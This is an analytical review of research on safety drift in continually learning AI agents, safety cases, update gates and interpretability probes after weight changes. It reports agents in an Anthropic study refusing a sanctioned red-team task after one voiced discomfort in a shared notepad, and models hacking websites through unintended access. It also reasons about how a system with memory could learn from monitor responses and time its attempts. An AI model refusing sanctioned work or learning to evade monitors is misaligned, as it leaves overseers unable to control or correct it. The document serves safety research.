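In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) followed AI office assistants through thousands of routine emails, memos and appointments. After every 200 interactions, they tested the assistant on the same 40 requests, none of which was an attack, using a read-only copy of its memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to the memory only if the same model answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In one case, an assistant had summarised two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

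The researchers tested eight memory designs, and most failed more often as the memory grew. Designs that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that relied on recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. Many of the requests had already caused failures in a pilot study, so these rates are not a good estimate of how often the designs would fail in everyday use. Failure rates also rose with memory size when requests were chosen at random, but they were lower.

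Using the same requests each time was important. When the researchers instead counted violations as an assistant worked through a real Enron mailbox, the count rose with or without a memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Failures still increased as the memory grew when the researchers shuffled the earlier interactions. This suggests that the content of a memory matters more than the exact order of events, at least for this kind of failure, which is encouraging for anyone who has to simulate one. However, one design with a tree-shaped memory did depend strongly on the order.

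A monitor that checked the retrieved notes before the assistant answered caught 97% to 98% of the failures. However, the reported overall accuracy scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false in a simulated medical practice, and about three in five in a university office.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested household agents on harmful instructions after every 20 steps of learning. The agents had learned only from harmless tasks, yet all seven models soon carried out more of the harmful instructions, and none returned to its original level. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. The researchers also ruled out longer prompts as the cause, which Shao and colleagues' memory experiment had not done. In a web browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful tasks before learning and 51% afterwards,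 but only 38% when the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Real coding sessions can change a model's manner too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied long sessions at several points and asked each copy a few personal questions, such as which programming language it liked best. Of 23 models, 17 moved away from an assistant's usual cautious manner by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with the same models after meaningless text of similar length. Naming a favourite language is harmless, but some models also became worse at following formatting instructions. One short reminder of how the assistant should behave restored almost all the models it was tried on.

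Averages can hide the worst cases. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned a trading skill and then practised unrelated ones. After adjusting for losses that occurred without learning, it found that one method, SkillOpt, lost 0.53 points of the original skill on average but 5.2 points in the worst tenth of cases. A company that looked only at the average across its customers would underestimate the harm to those worst affected.

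These changes came at different times. Most of the household agents' decline came early, the office assistants' failures increased with the amount stored, and Shao and colleagues' customer service agent collapsed after about 60 rounds. Evaluators therefore need to test often at the beginning and keep testing even after the results look stable.

All of these agents had fixed weights. The closest tests of weight-based learning are still short experiments, such as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three rounds of fine-tuning and Absolute Zero's 200 steps of self-training. A trajectory test over months of weight changes would have to use many copies of a model, because a single copy shows only one of the ways the model could change.

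### Testing a new checkpoint every five hours

Suppose a developer produces a new checkpoint every five hours, about as often as Cursor does, and a thorough safety test takes three days. By the time a result arrives, the developer has produced about 14 newer checkpoints. The developer could test every checkpoint by running about 14 tests at once, but each result would still take three days. If the developer waits for each result before releasing a checkpoint, users always get a model that is three days behind the newest one.

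If a test wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of acceptable checkpoints, a developer who tests 144 checkpoints in a 30-day month should expect 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false alarms when all of them are acceptable. Staff who have to investigate nearly two false alarms a week may stop taking alarms seriously. The developer can require stronger evidence before the test raises an alarm, but the test will then miss more real failures.

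Suppose, for example, that the test gives each checkpoint a risk score. Acceptable checkpoints score 20 on average and dangerous ones score 30. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.

| Alarm sounds above a score of | False-positive rate | False alarms per month | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.6 | 5% | 7.2 | 20% |
| 29.3 | 1% | 1.4 | 43% |
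| 32.4 | 0.1% | 0.14 | 72% |

With the strictest threshold, the developer can expect a false alarm about once in seven months, but each test misses almost three-quarters of the dangerous checkpoints. Later tests may catch a problem that persists. The chance of missing it five times in a row is about 20%, provided that each test uses new questions so that the tests' errors are independent. For such a problem, the strictest threshold adds about a day of exposure. The tests will usually miss a problem that lasts for only one checkpoint.

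A better approach is to repeat the test after an alarm. If the developer acts only when a checkpoint scores above 26.6 on two independent tests, false alarms fall to 0.36 a month and the tests miss 35% of dangerous checkpoints. A single test with as few false alarms would miss 62%. Longer tests also help. If four times as many questions halve the standard deviation, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% misses about 3%. With much more testing, the developer can therefore have few false alarms and miss few dangerous checkpoints, but Chan considers current evaluation methods already too expensive to run continually.

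### Drift limits, gates and rollback

A drift limit, whether it blocks further change or triggers new tests, has to measure change from the tested version, not from the previous version. If the limit allowed each update to raise a model's compliance with harmful requests by half a percentage point over the previous version, 144 updates could raise it by 72 points.

Developers cannot measure this distance by comparing weights alone. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that harmful outputs can also come from changes in a model's activations, so it constrains both weights and activations. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* defines the limit as a tolerance for lost safety, which is closer to what matters. But measuring that loss means checking how safe the model remains when its weights shift in several directions, which takes too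 much computation to do throughout training. A tight limit also restricts useful learning. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested three ways for agents to learn from a changing series of tasks, and the methods that adapted more also overwrote more of what the agents had learned.

For gated updates, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tests that the system has not trained on, a separate environment for running them, and final approval by an authority that the update cannot alter. Gates can also improve performance. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a simulated robot reached 73.8% when it adopted only updates that had proved to be improvements, and 65.8% when it updated on a fixed schedule. The paper warns that a strict gate also rejects useful updates, so developers should report how much learning it prevents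 as well as how many errors it stops.

A gate can still miss a loss of protection that changes no test result. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how this happens when safeguards overlap. Suppose two separate checks prevent an agent from deleting customers' files. If an update removes one, the test results stay the same because the other still works. The gate accepts the update, and the agent is left without a backup. Mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately remove a check to see whether any test fails, could help. Updates that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which is a reason to test the whole system and not just the latest change.

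If a bad update gets through, the developer can roll the system back to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues showed that the earlier version may have the same fault, so it should first pass the current tests. Rollback discards good lessons along with bad ones. If a fault began on day 3 and the developer discovers it on day 20, a full rollback discards about 82 checkpoints. Detailed logs of what the system learned, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests regulators could require, might help the developer find the harmful update and retrain without it. Rollback also can't undo what the system has already done. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of an object that a robot has crushed. A leaked password or a payment to the wrong person may be just as irreversible.

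### Would frozen snapshots be enough?

Companies could avoid much of this difficulty by letting a system learn in private and releasing only frozen snapshots that have passed a full set of tests. Users would always have a tested model, as they do now, and the company could replace it as often as it could complete the tests. This would solve most of the problem for lessons that all customers can share. A delay of a few days would matter little when ordinary releases are months apart. The snapshots would still need broader tests than usual, because their most recent training would have come from live use.

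The system that keeps learning inside the company would remain a risk to the company and to anyone its actions affect. Frozen snapshots also prevent the weights from adapting to an individual customer between releases, which is a large part of the appeal of continual learning. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 updates a day, and nobody could test each one thoroughly. If such models proved much more useful than snapshots, competition might push developers to release them anyway.

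Snapshots also don't stop an assistant from accumulating notes, which is how the agents in the 2026 trajectory tests went wrong. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 50 to 200 sessions in more than 400 trials. The agents generally became less reliable, even though their weights were fixed. Replacing the model that maintained a memory caused some agents to lose facts they had kept until then, though memories that stored material for later searches were almost unaffected. Before replacing a snapshot, a company should therefore test the new one with memories that the old one wrote.

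A company couldn't do this for every customer, but it could test a sample, focusing on the largest and oldest memories. If an assistant that learns through text starts to behave badly, the company can clear its memory and immediately return it to the configuration the company tested, but the customer loses everything the assistant had learned.

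## Can a safety case be made for a system that keeps learning?

Developers can make a safety case for a system that keeps learning, but only if they also argue that later versions will stay safe. The usual safety arguments assume that a system changes little after its tests. Learning weakens that assumption most for arguments that rely on the system's good character. Researchers have proposed safety cases that developers revise as new evidence arrives, but these still depend on testing the system as it changes.

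### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases are established in other fields, including six industries in the UK. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could use them. The developer starts by claiming that a system used in a particular setting is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. "Unlikely" might mean a probability below 0.1% during a stated period, called the deployment window.

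That claim is too broad to test, so the developer divides it into smaller ones. The developer first lists specific outcomes to rule out, such as the system helping terrorists build a biological weapon. It then states its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. Next, it assesses each part of the system separately. Finally, it considers whether parts that are safe on their own could cause harm together.

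Evidence supports a claim only through an argument that connects the two. Suppose a model scores poorly on questions about dangerous biology. The score is evidence that the model can't help build a weapon if anyone able to help would do well on those questions, and if the model answered as well as it could. A reviewer can accept the score and still reject either condition.

Google DeepMind published a case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and stealth matching that of the most skilled people to do so, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the idea that severe harm requires such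 stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's case included long-term memory. This matters a lot for a system that learns, because saved notes about a company's procedures could give a model some of the situational awareness it lacked in the tests.

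### Which premises does learning weaken?

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). Someone might also believe the diamond is safe because the head of a security company says so (deference).

In an inability argument, experts work out how someone could cause harm with the system and design safe proxy tasks that require similar skills. If the system fails at the proxy tasks, it presumably can't do the harmful ones. Clymer and colleagues include the premise that the system will stay incapable even if it learns or someone modifies it during the deployment window. Their example of how this premise could fail is a system that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers weapon-making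 steps that it did not know before.

Inability arguments are partly protected against learning after release, because evaluators are supposed to fine-tune the system on the proxy tasks before concluding that it can't do them. If it still fails after training on expert demonstrations, a few weeks of ordinary use probably won't teach it. Developers can also check for a margin of safety by testing whether the system fails at much easier versions of the task, but they need to run these tests with a well-filled memory. The AI doctor in *MedEvoEval* did far better with a memory, so testing it without one would have made its margin look much larger.

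Inability arguments are also likely to become less useful as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on them, but later systems will be capable of serious harm, and the methods for supporting other arguments are much less established.

A control argument claims that outside safeguards, such as monitoring, would stop the system from causing harm. A safeguard designed for a badly behaved model can still work after a well-behaved model changes for the worse, so control is a natural fallback for systems that learn. The argument fails if the system learns to get around the safeguards. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judges that the model is unlikely to defeat the monitors, partly because it lacks information about their weaknesses and gets no feedback on attempts to exploit them. A system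 that remembered which of its actions had triggered a response from the monitors would have some of that feedback.

Trustworthiness arguments are the most vulnerable to continual learning. Evaluators observe good behaviour in many situations and infer that it will continue throughout the deployment window. The main danger with a frozen model is that an unusual input brings out a tendency the tests missed, whereas a learning system's tendencies can themselves change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model lost much of its caution through training on harmless tasks, so an accurate test of the original would have misled evaluators about the later model. Evaluators can prepare for new abilities by training a copy to acquire them, but they can't give a copy every experience that might alter its character.

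Deference arguments rely on the judgment of a trusted AI adviser. If the adviser also keeps learning, the developer needs evidence that both the adviser and the system it assessed have stayed trustworthy.

### How quickly can a premise fail?

Suppose each update has a 1% chance of breaking a premise of the safety case, independently of the other updates. The chance that the premise survives *n* updates is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.74 after 30 updates and 0.24 after 144. A system that updates every five hours reaches 144 in a month. To keep the chance of survival at 95% for that month, the developer would have to reduce the risk per update to about 1 in 2,800.

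These results depend heavily on independence. The table compares four sets of assumptions.

| Risk that an update breaks the premise | Premise survives 30 updates | Premise survives 144 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each time, independently | 74% | 24% |
| 10% each time if the learning method is flawed, otherwise zero; a 10% chance that it is flawed | 90% | 90% |
| 1% at first, rising by 0.1 percentage points with each update | 47% | Almost 0% |
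| 1% each time, independently, but a test blocks four in five bad updates | 94% | 75% |

In the second row, the first update still has an average risk of 1%. But the updates share a cause of failure, so a developer with a sound learning method can keep updating without ever breaking the premise. In general, if every update has the same unknown risk, the premise is at least as likely to hold as with independent updates of the same average risk. The third row describes drift, where each update starts from a version further from the tested one. The last row uses a test that misses 20% of dangerous updates, assuming that its misses are also independent.

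Independence also affects how much a developer can learn from a good record. In the second row, if the premise still holds after 30 updates, the probability that the method is flawed falls from 10% to about 0.5%. In the first row, the 31st update is as risky as the first. Real systems have followed more than one pattern, since Shao and colleagues found both gradual declines and sudden collapse. A developer would therefore need evidence about a particular learning method before choosing a row.

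### Safety cases that developers keep up to date

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to revise a safety case as a system and its surroundings change, using methods borrowed from the self-driving vehicle industry. The paper's software links claims in the case to indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the software flags the claim and helps people find the other parts of the argument that depend on it. The paper demonstrates the approach on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks.

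For example, the developer of an office assistant might claim that it won't reveal one employee's pay to another, because it did so in only one of 500 tests. Every day, the developer tests a copy of the assistant, with its current memory, on new requests. If the failure rate rises above 1%, the claim lapses, and the assistant stops learning and returns to an earlier memory that passes the current tests.

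The claim should also lapse when its evidence gets too old, perhaps after 30 updates without a full test. Otherwise it might remain in force only because nobody had checked it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers justify how long a safety case stays valid and specify what would invalidate it. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to reassess a system before extending its deployment window, and to revoke its certification if new evidence undermines the case. They mention learning after release as one reason to keep monitoring.

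Keeping such a case current could take a lot of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that live data may produce too much evidence to handle, that revising arguments automatically is computationally hard, and that the field lacks common standards. Human review is also much slower than the learning it would have to follow. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case. In that time, a system that updates every five hours would change more than 400 times. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its models. Even that review would span almost five updates. Software would have to make most of the revisions, and people would mainly review the rules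 it follows.

Indicators also work better for frequent, minor harms than for catastrophes. A developer can count privacy violations, but can't wait for a catastrophe to find out that a claim was false. For catastrophes, the indicator must measure a warning sign, such as the system helping with dangerous requests more often. Learning could change how well that sign predicts the harm.

### Certifying the learning process

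A regulator could instead certify how a system learns, without reviewing every resulting version. Medical regulators already approve some plans for changing a device before the changes are made. The reasoning would resemble a mathematical proof by induction. If the first version is safe, and every permitted update to a safe version produces another safe one, then all later versions are safe.

The claim about updates is much harder to support than the claim about the first version. The developer would have to define what the system may learn from and how much it may differ from the tested version. Each update would need to pass a test that the system can't influence, and the developer would need a good estimate of how often that test misses a dangerous update. Trajectory evaluation could then provide evidence about the whole procedure. The certificate should expire if the developer adds a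 new source of data or a powerful new tool, since the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

A safety case for a system that keeps learning is most practical where the developer can specify exactly what the system may do. Zhang and colleagues could do this for authorising actions, but nobody can yet do it for honesty. Even Zhang and colleagues' programs could pass every test and then become unsafe when the researchers added a new rule.

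Developers already rely partly on arguments about the development process. Anthropic has seen no sign of dangerous, coherent goals in earlier models, and reasons that its development methods tend to produce models without them. The company gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from the previous model was unusually large. Continual learning would usually involve much smaller steps, so each version should resemble the one before, although many small changes can add up.

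Other parts of Anthropic's process would be harder to preserve. Before training, the company checks its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It had an early version of Mythos Preview score each environment out of 100 for how much it might encourage the model to seek power or pursue sweeping real-world goals. The automated check failed to evaluate 0.3% of the environments, and none of the others scored above 18. People examined the unscored environments and all those that scored above 5, and found nothing concerning. The company could do this because it had the environments before training began. A model that trains on customers' work would learn in environments that nobody had reviewed.

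Anthropic also notes that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the report's conclusions do not automatically apply to similar later models. The company expects to repeat the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change the overall result. If a model's weights changed every few hours, Anthropic would need a quick and reliable way to tell which updates required a new analysis.

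### What companies published in 2026

Some AI companies publish risk reports, which resemble safety cases but are usually less formal. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examines whether these reports consider the risk that an initially well-behaved model acquires dangerous aims during use and passes them on to other copies. It cites a real example of an unwanted trait spreading after release, in which xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a time.

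Redwood found no substantive analysis of loss of control in Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1, xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, though OpenAI provided more relevant evidence. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed that risk overall but did not discuss spread during use. Redwood names the Mythos Preview report as the only exception, but Anthropic had made nearly the same argument in its earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

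According to that argument, copies of Claude communicate mainly through text, such as code and messages, which employees or automated monitors may read. If a harmful plan reached hundreds of copies over several days, someone would probably notice. The argument depends on the updates being readable, so it suits agents that learn through written notes. It would not cover harmful lessons spread through shared weight updates or memories stored as numbers, both of which Redwood mentions as possible future channels.

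Redwood largely agrees that the risk from Mythos Preview was low, because the model was not good enough at carrying out long, secret plans. It expects future models to overcome that limitation soon. It also criticises Anthropic's overall assessment for treating the model's motives at the start of deployment as representative of its motives throughout. Redwood wants Anthropic to assess how stable those motives are, and to add the spread of misalignment during use to its list of ways a model could cause serious harm.

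Anthropic's August 2026 report describes an attitude spreading through text, according to *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Researchers had asked a group of agents to find training data that could cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused to continue as well. After three days, a supervisor investigated because the work was going slowly. The refusal may have been reasonable, but the incident is mixed evidence for Anthropic's argument. A person discovered the spread within days, but a harmful attitude that didn't slow the work might have lasted longer.

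Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a formal safety case. It sets out eight main claims about misalignment and four limitations, and none of their headings mentions memory or learning after release. The report divides the main risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it multiplies the probability of the problem by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

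Learning after release does not fit well into these categories. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic expects broad misalignment to show up during training or evaluation. But a system could develop a broad tendency after release that was absent from every earlier test. An explainer on the report, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, summarises one supporting argument as the view that misaligned behaviour is highly unlikely to appear in use if nothing similar appeared during training. When a system trains on its own use, the developer can't observe all of its training before release.

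The report also argues that a misaligned model would probably attempt harmful actions several times, giving monitors several chances to catch it. The Mythos Preview report supports this with a calculation. If a model has the same independent probability of attacking at each of many good opportunities, there is at least about a 63% chance that it attacks either never or more than once, whatever that probability is. But attempts by a system with a memory are not independent. After a failure, it might record what went wrong and wait for a better opportunity, although monitors could find that record.

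Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice even repeated problems. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a later review. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

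Outside reviewers had limited means of resolving that uncertainty. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe the review as relatively lightweight. They expect different terms for future reviews. For a system that keeps learning, reviewers would also need continuing access to test results and update records, because the developer's report alone can't show whether the system has changed since the report was written.

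## Do interpretability tools still work after a model's weights change?

Interpretability tools often become less accurate when a model's weights change, but the information they detect usually remains in the model. Developers can therefore repair many of the tools, sometimes without new labelled examples. It is harder to show that a safety mechanism still controls the model's behaviour, because a tool may still detect an intact mechanism after it has stopped affecting that behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from studies of a single round of further training, so it may not apply to models that learn from users for months.

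### What each tool fits to one model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on the weights, so the same sentence produces different activations after an update. Researchers fit most interpretability tools to the activations of one version of a model.

A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to estimate, for example, whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose the multipliers using a few hundred labelled examples. The multipliers define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a set of activations lies. This takes so little computation that a company can run a probe on every request.

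A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that splits a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal. The autoencoder learns its features by reconstructing one model's activations, so they may no longer fit the model's activations after an update. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that an autoencoder is often unnecessary because most neurons in large models are understandable by themselves. If so, developers would often have no autoencoder to refit, but they would still need to check whether an update had changed what each neuron does.

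A circuit map shows how features affect one another to produce a behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced one such mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature to reduce the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

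A map like this can go out of date if the features or the connections between them change. Researchers cannot simply read a new map from the updated weights, because a strong connection can join two features that never interact on real text (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*).

### When the direction turns

An idealised example shows how an update can weaken a probe. Suppose harmful requests score an average of 2 standard deviations above zero and harmless ones 2 below, with each group's scores following a bell curve. If the probe flags any request that scores above zero, it misclassifies 2.3% of each group.

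Now suppose that further training turns the direction that separates the groups by an angle *θ*, while the probe goes on measuring along the old direction. The groups are as far apart as before, but the probe detects only part of the distance between them. Their average scores become ±2 cos *θ*, and the error rate is

error = Φ(−2 cos *θ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

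| Turn | Average scores | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | ±2 | 2.3% |
| 30° | ±1.73 | 4.2% |
| 60° | ±1 | 15.9% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% |

At 90 degrees the probe does no better than chance, but a new probe fitted to the updated model would again be wrong only 2.3% of the time. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the distinction.

Small turns add up much faster when they all go the same way. Suppose each update turns the direction by half a degree and the developer updates the model every five hours. If every turn goes the same way, the total reaches 60 degrees after 120 updates, or 25 days. If each turn goes in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, reaching 60 degrees takes about 18,000 updates, or more than ten years. A steady pressure, such as a reward for pleasing users, could therefore make a probe obsolete much sooner than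 random variation in the training data would.

### Probes after real updates

Real probes sometimes do better than this geometry predicts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor had trained on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the other was the developer's chat version. The successors' training had turned the direction between harmless and harmful requests by 17 to 35 degrees.

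Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, and moving them to the successors changed their AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. On the DeepSeek-trained successors, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. This is probably because a probe does not measure exactly along the line between the two groups' averages, so part of the turn can happen in directions that don't affect its score.

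Other probes are much more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two models and tested them again after updating the models in twelve ways. After quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, only 1% to 3% of cases lost 0.05 or more of AUC. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% did, and about one in seven fell below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of cases involving personal information had a serious loss, compared with 8% of those that distinguished requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them.

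The two studies are more consistent than they appear. Duan's robust refusal probes and Tsatsos's probes both used XSTest, which contrasts harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones, such as how to kill a person. The direction that separates these two kinds of request may be unusually stable. If one probe still works after an update, that doesn't show that a developer's other probes do.

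When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions, calculated a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the loss or brought the AUC above 0.70. The method requires the developer to keep the old model or its activations.

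A company with many probes and frequent updates may not have time to check them all. Duan trained a program to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the updated model was tested. Checking the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than choosing the same number by simpler methods.

Developers could instead build probes that depend less on how one model arranges its activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference examples, called anchors. These angles would stay the same if training rotated all the activations together. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and keeps the old probe. These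 probes withstood fine-tuning better than ordinary ones and often worked even on a different company's model. But a probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a new probe fitted to that model scored about 0.785.

### Probes during longer training

A system that learns continually would go through many updates in a row. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) came closer to this by following a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Their prompts paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked which task belonged to one of the names. A probe fitted before the reinforcement learning identified the correct task 86.4% of the time at first and 71.4% at the end. The accuracy of probes refitted along the way also fell, to 79.2%. Refitting therefore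 recovered only about half of the loss, which is much less encouraging than Duan's result.

Some probes remain useful through far more training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used activations to predict how well a model would do on standard tests. A probe fitted after 400,000 steps of pre-training still had an AUC of 0.74 after 2.6 million steps. Another design, which added small adjustments to the model's own weights, became obsolete as those weights changed. But both results come from pre-training, which is large, varied and controlled by the developer, so they don't show how well a safety probe would work if a model learned from its users for a year.

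### Feature dictionaries on updated models

How well a sparse autoencoder works after a model's weights change also varies between models. Tsatsos summarises a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who fitted sparse autoencoders to base models and used them on the chat versions. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one fitted to the chat model. On an early Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

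Features can also change meaning even when reconstruction remains good. Galichin and colleagues tested three families of models in 2026 and found that base dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse, according to Tsatsos. The old features remained relevant but activated in different patterns. If a feature labelled "refusal" began to respond to any formal tone, a monitor would report refusals that had not happened. Someone has to recheck the labels after an update, which is more work than checking one overall score.

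### Comparing two versions

The change between two versions of a model can be informative. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through each model and its original, then averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the model had learned.

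An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With these clues and five prompts to each pair of models, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Getting the clues did not require access to the training data, so an outside auditor with both versions of a model could use the same method.

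The method works much less well when the training data is varied. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly reduced the traces, and ordinary chat training left little or none. Real use would probably resemble the mixed training, since a coding assistant might work on thousands of different projects in a day. However, Minder and colleagues could still read the traces of narrow training when they compared the fine-tuned models with base versions that had not yet had chat training. A developer might therefore detect a concentrated batch of bad examples even among many other changes, but miss the same examples if they arrived gradually among varied ones.

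Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, can help to catch such examples before training. They are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract a vector from a plain-language description of the trait. To screen a training example, a developer measures how far its activations differ from the base model's along that vector. If the difference is large, training on the example is likely to strengthen the trait. This method can catch examples that text-based filters miss. Developers can also suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model runs.

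OpenAI researchers found related "persona features" in 2025 that can control emergent misalignment. A company could use such measurements as one check in a gated update, rejecting a day's conversations if they pushed the model towards flattery or deceit. The measurements cover only the traits someone thought to describe, and the vectors would become less accurate as the weights changed. Recomputing them is fairly easy, but it would make sense to keep the original vectors too, as a fixed reference for measuring how far the model had moved from the tested version.

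### Are the brakes still connected?

In the essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez proposes checking, after every batch of updates, whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour are still present. Barez compares ordinary tests to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its engine afterwards, but an examiner who understood the car could check whether the brakes were still connected to the wheels.

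Barez argues that checking a model's internal mechanisms might work better than repeating behavioural tests. Nobody can try every possible prompt, but if 50 features implement refusal, a program can check all 50. Such checks might also take little enough compute to run on every batch of updates, and they might show a mechanism weakening before the model's behaviour changes. Barez acknowledges that the necessary tools do not yet exist.

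The proposal depends on knowing which 50 features to check. If refusal also relied on a 51st, an update could damage refusal without any warning. The checks could also raise false alarms, because Duan's results show that a probe can fail while the information it was trained to detect survives. Whoever runs the checks would need to refit or realign the tools before concluding that a feature had disappeared. Barez also suggests keeping safety behaviour in separate components with fixed weights. This would help, but those components would still receive altered activations from the rest of the network.

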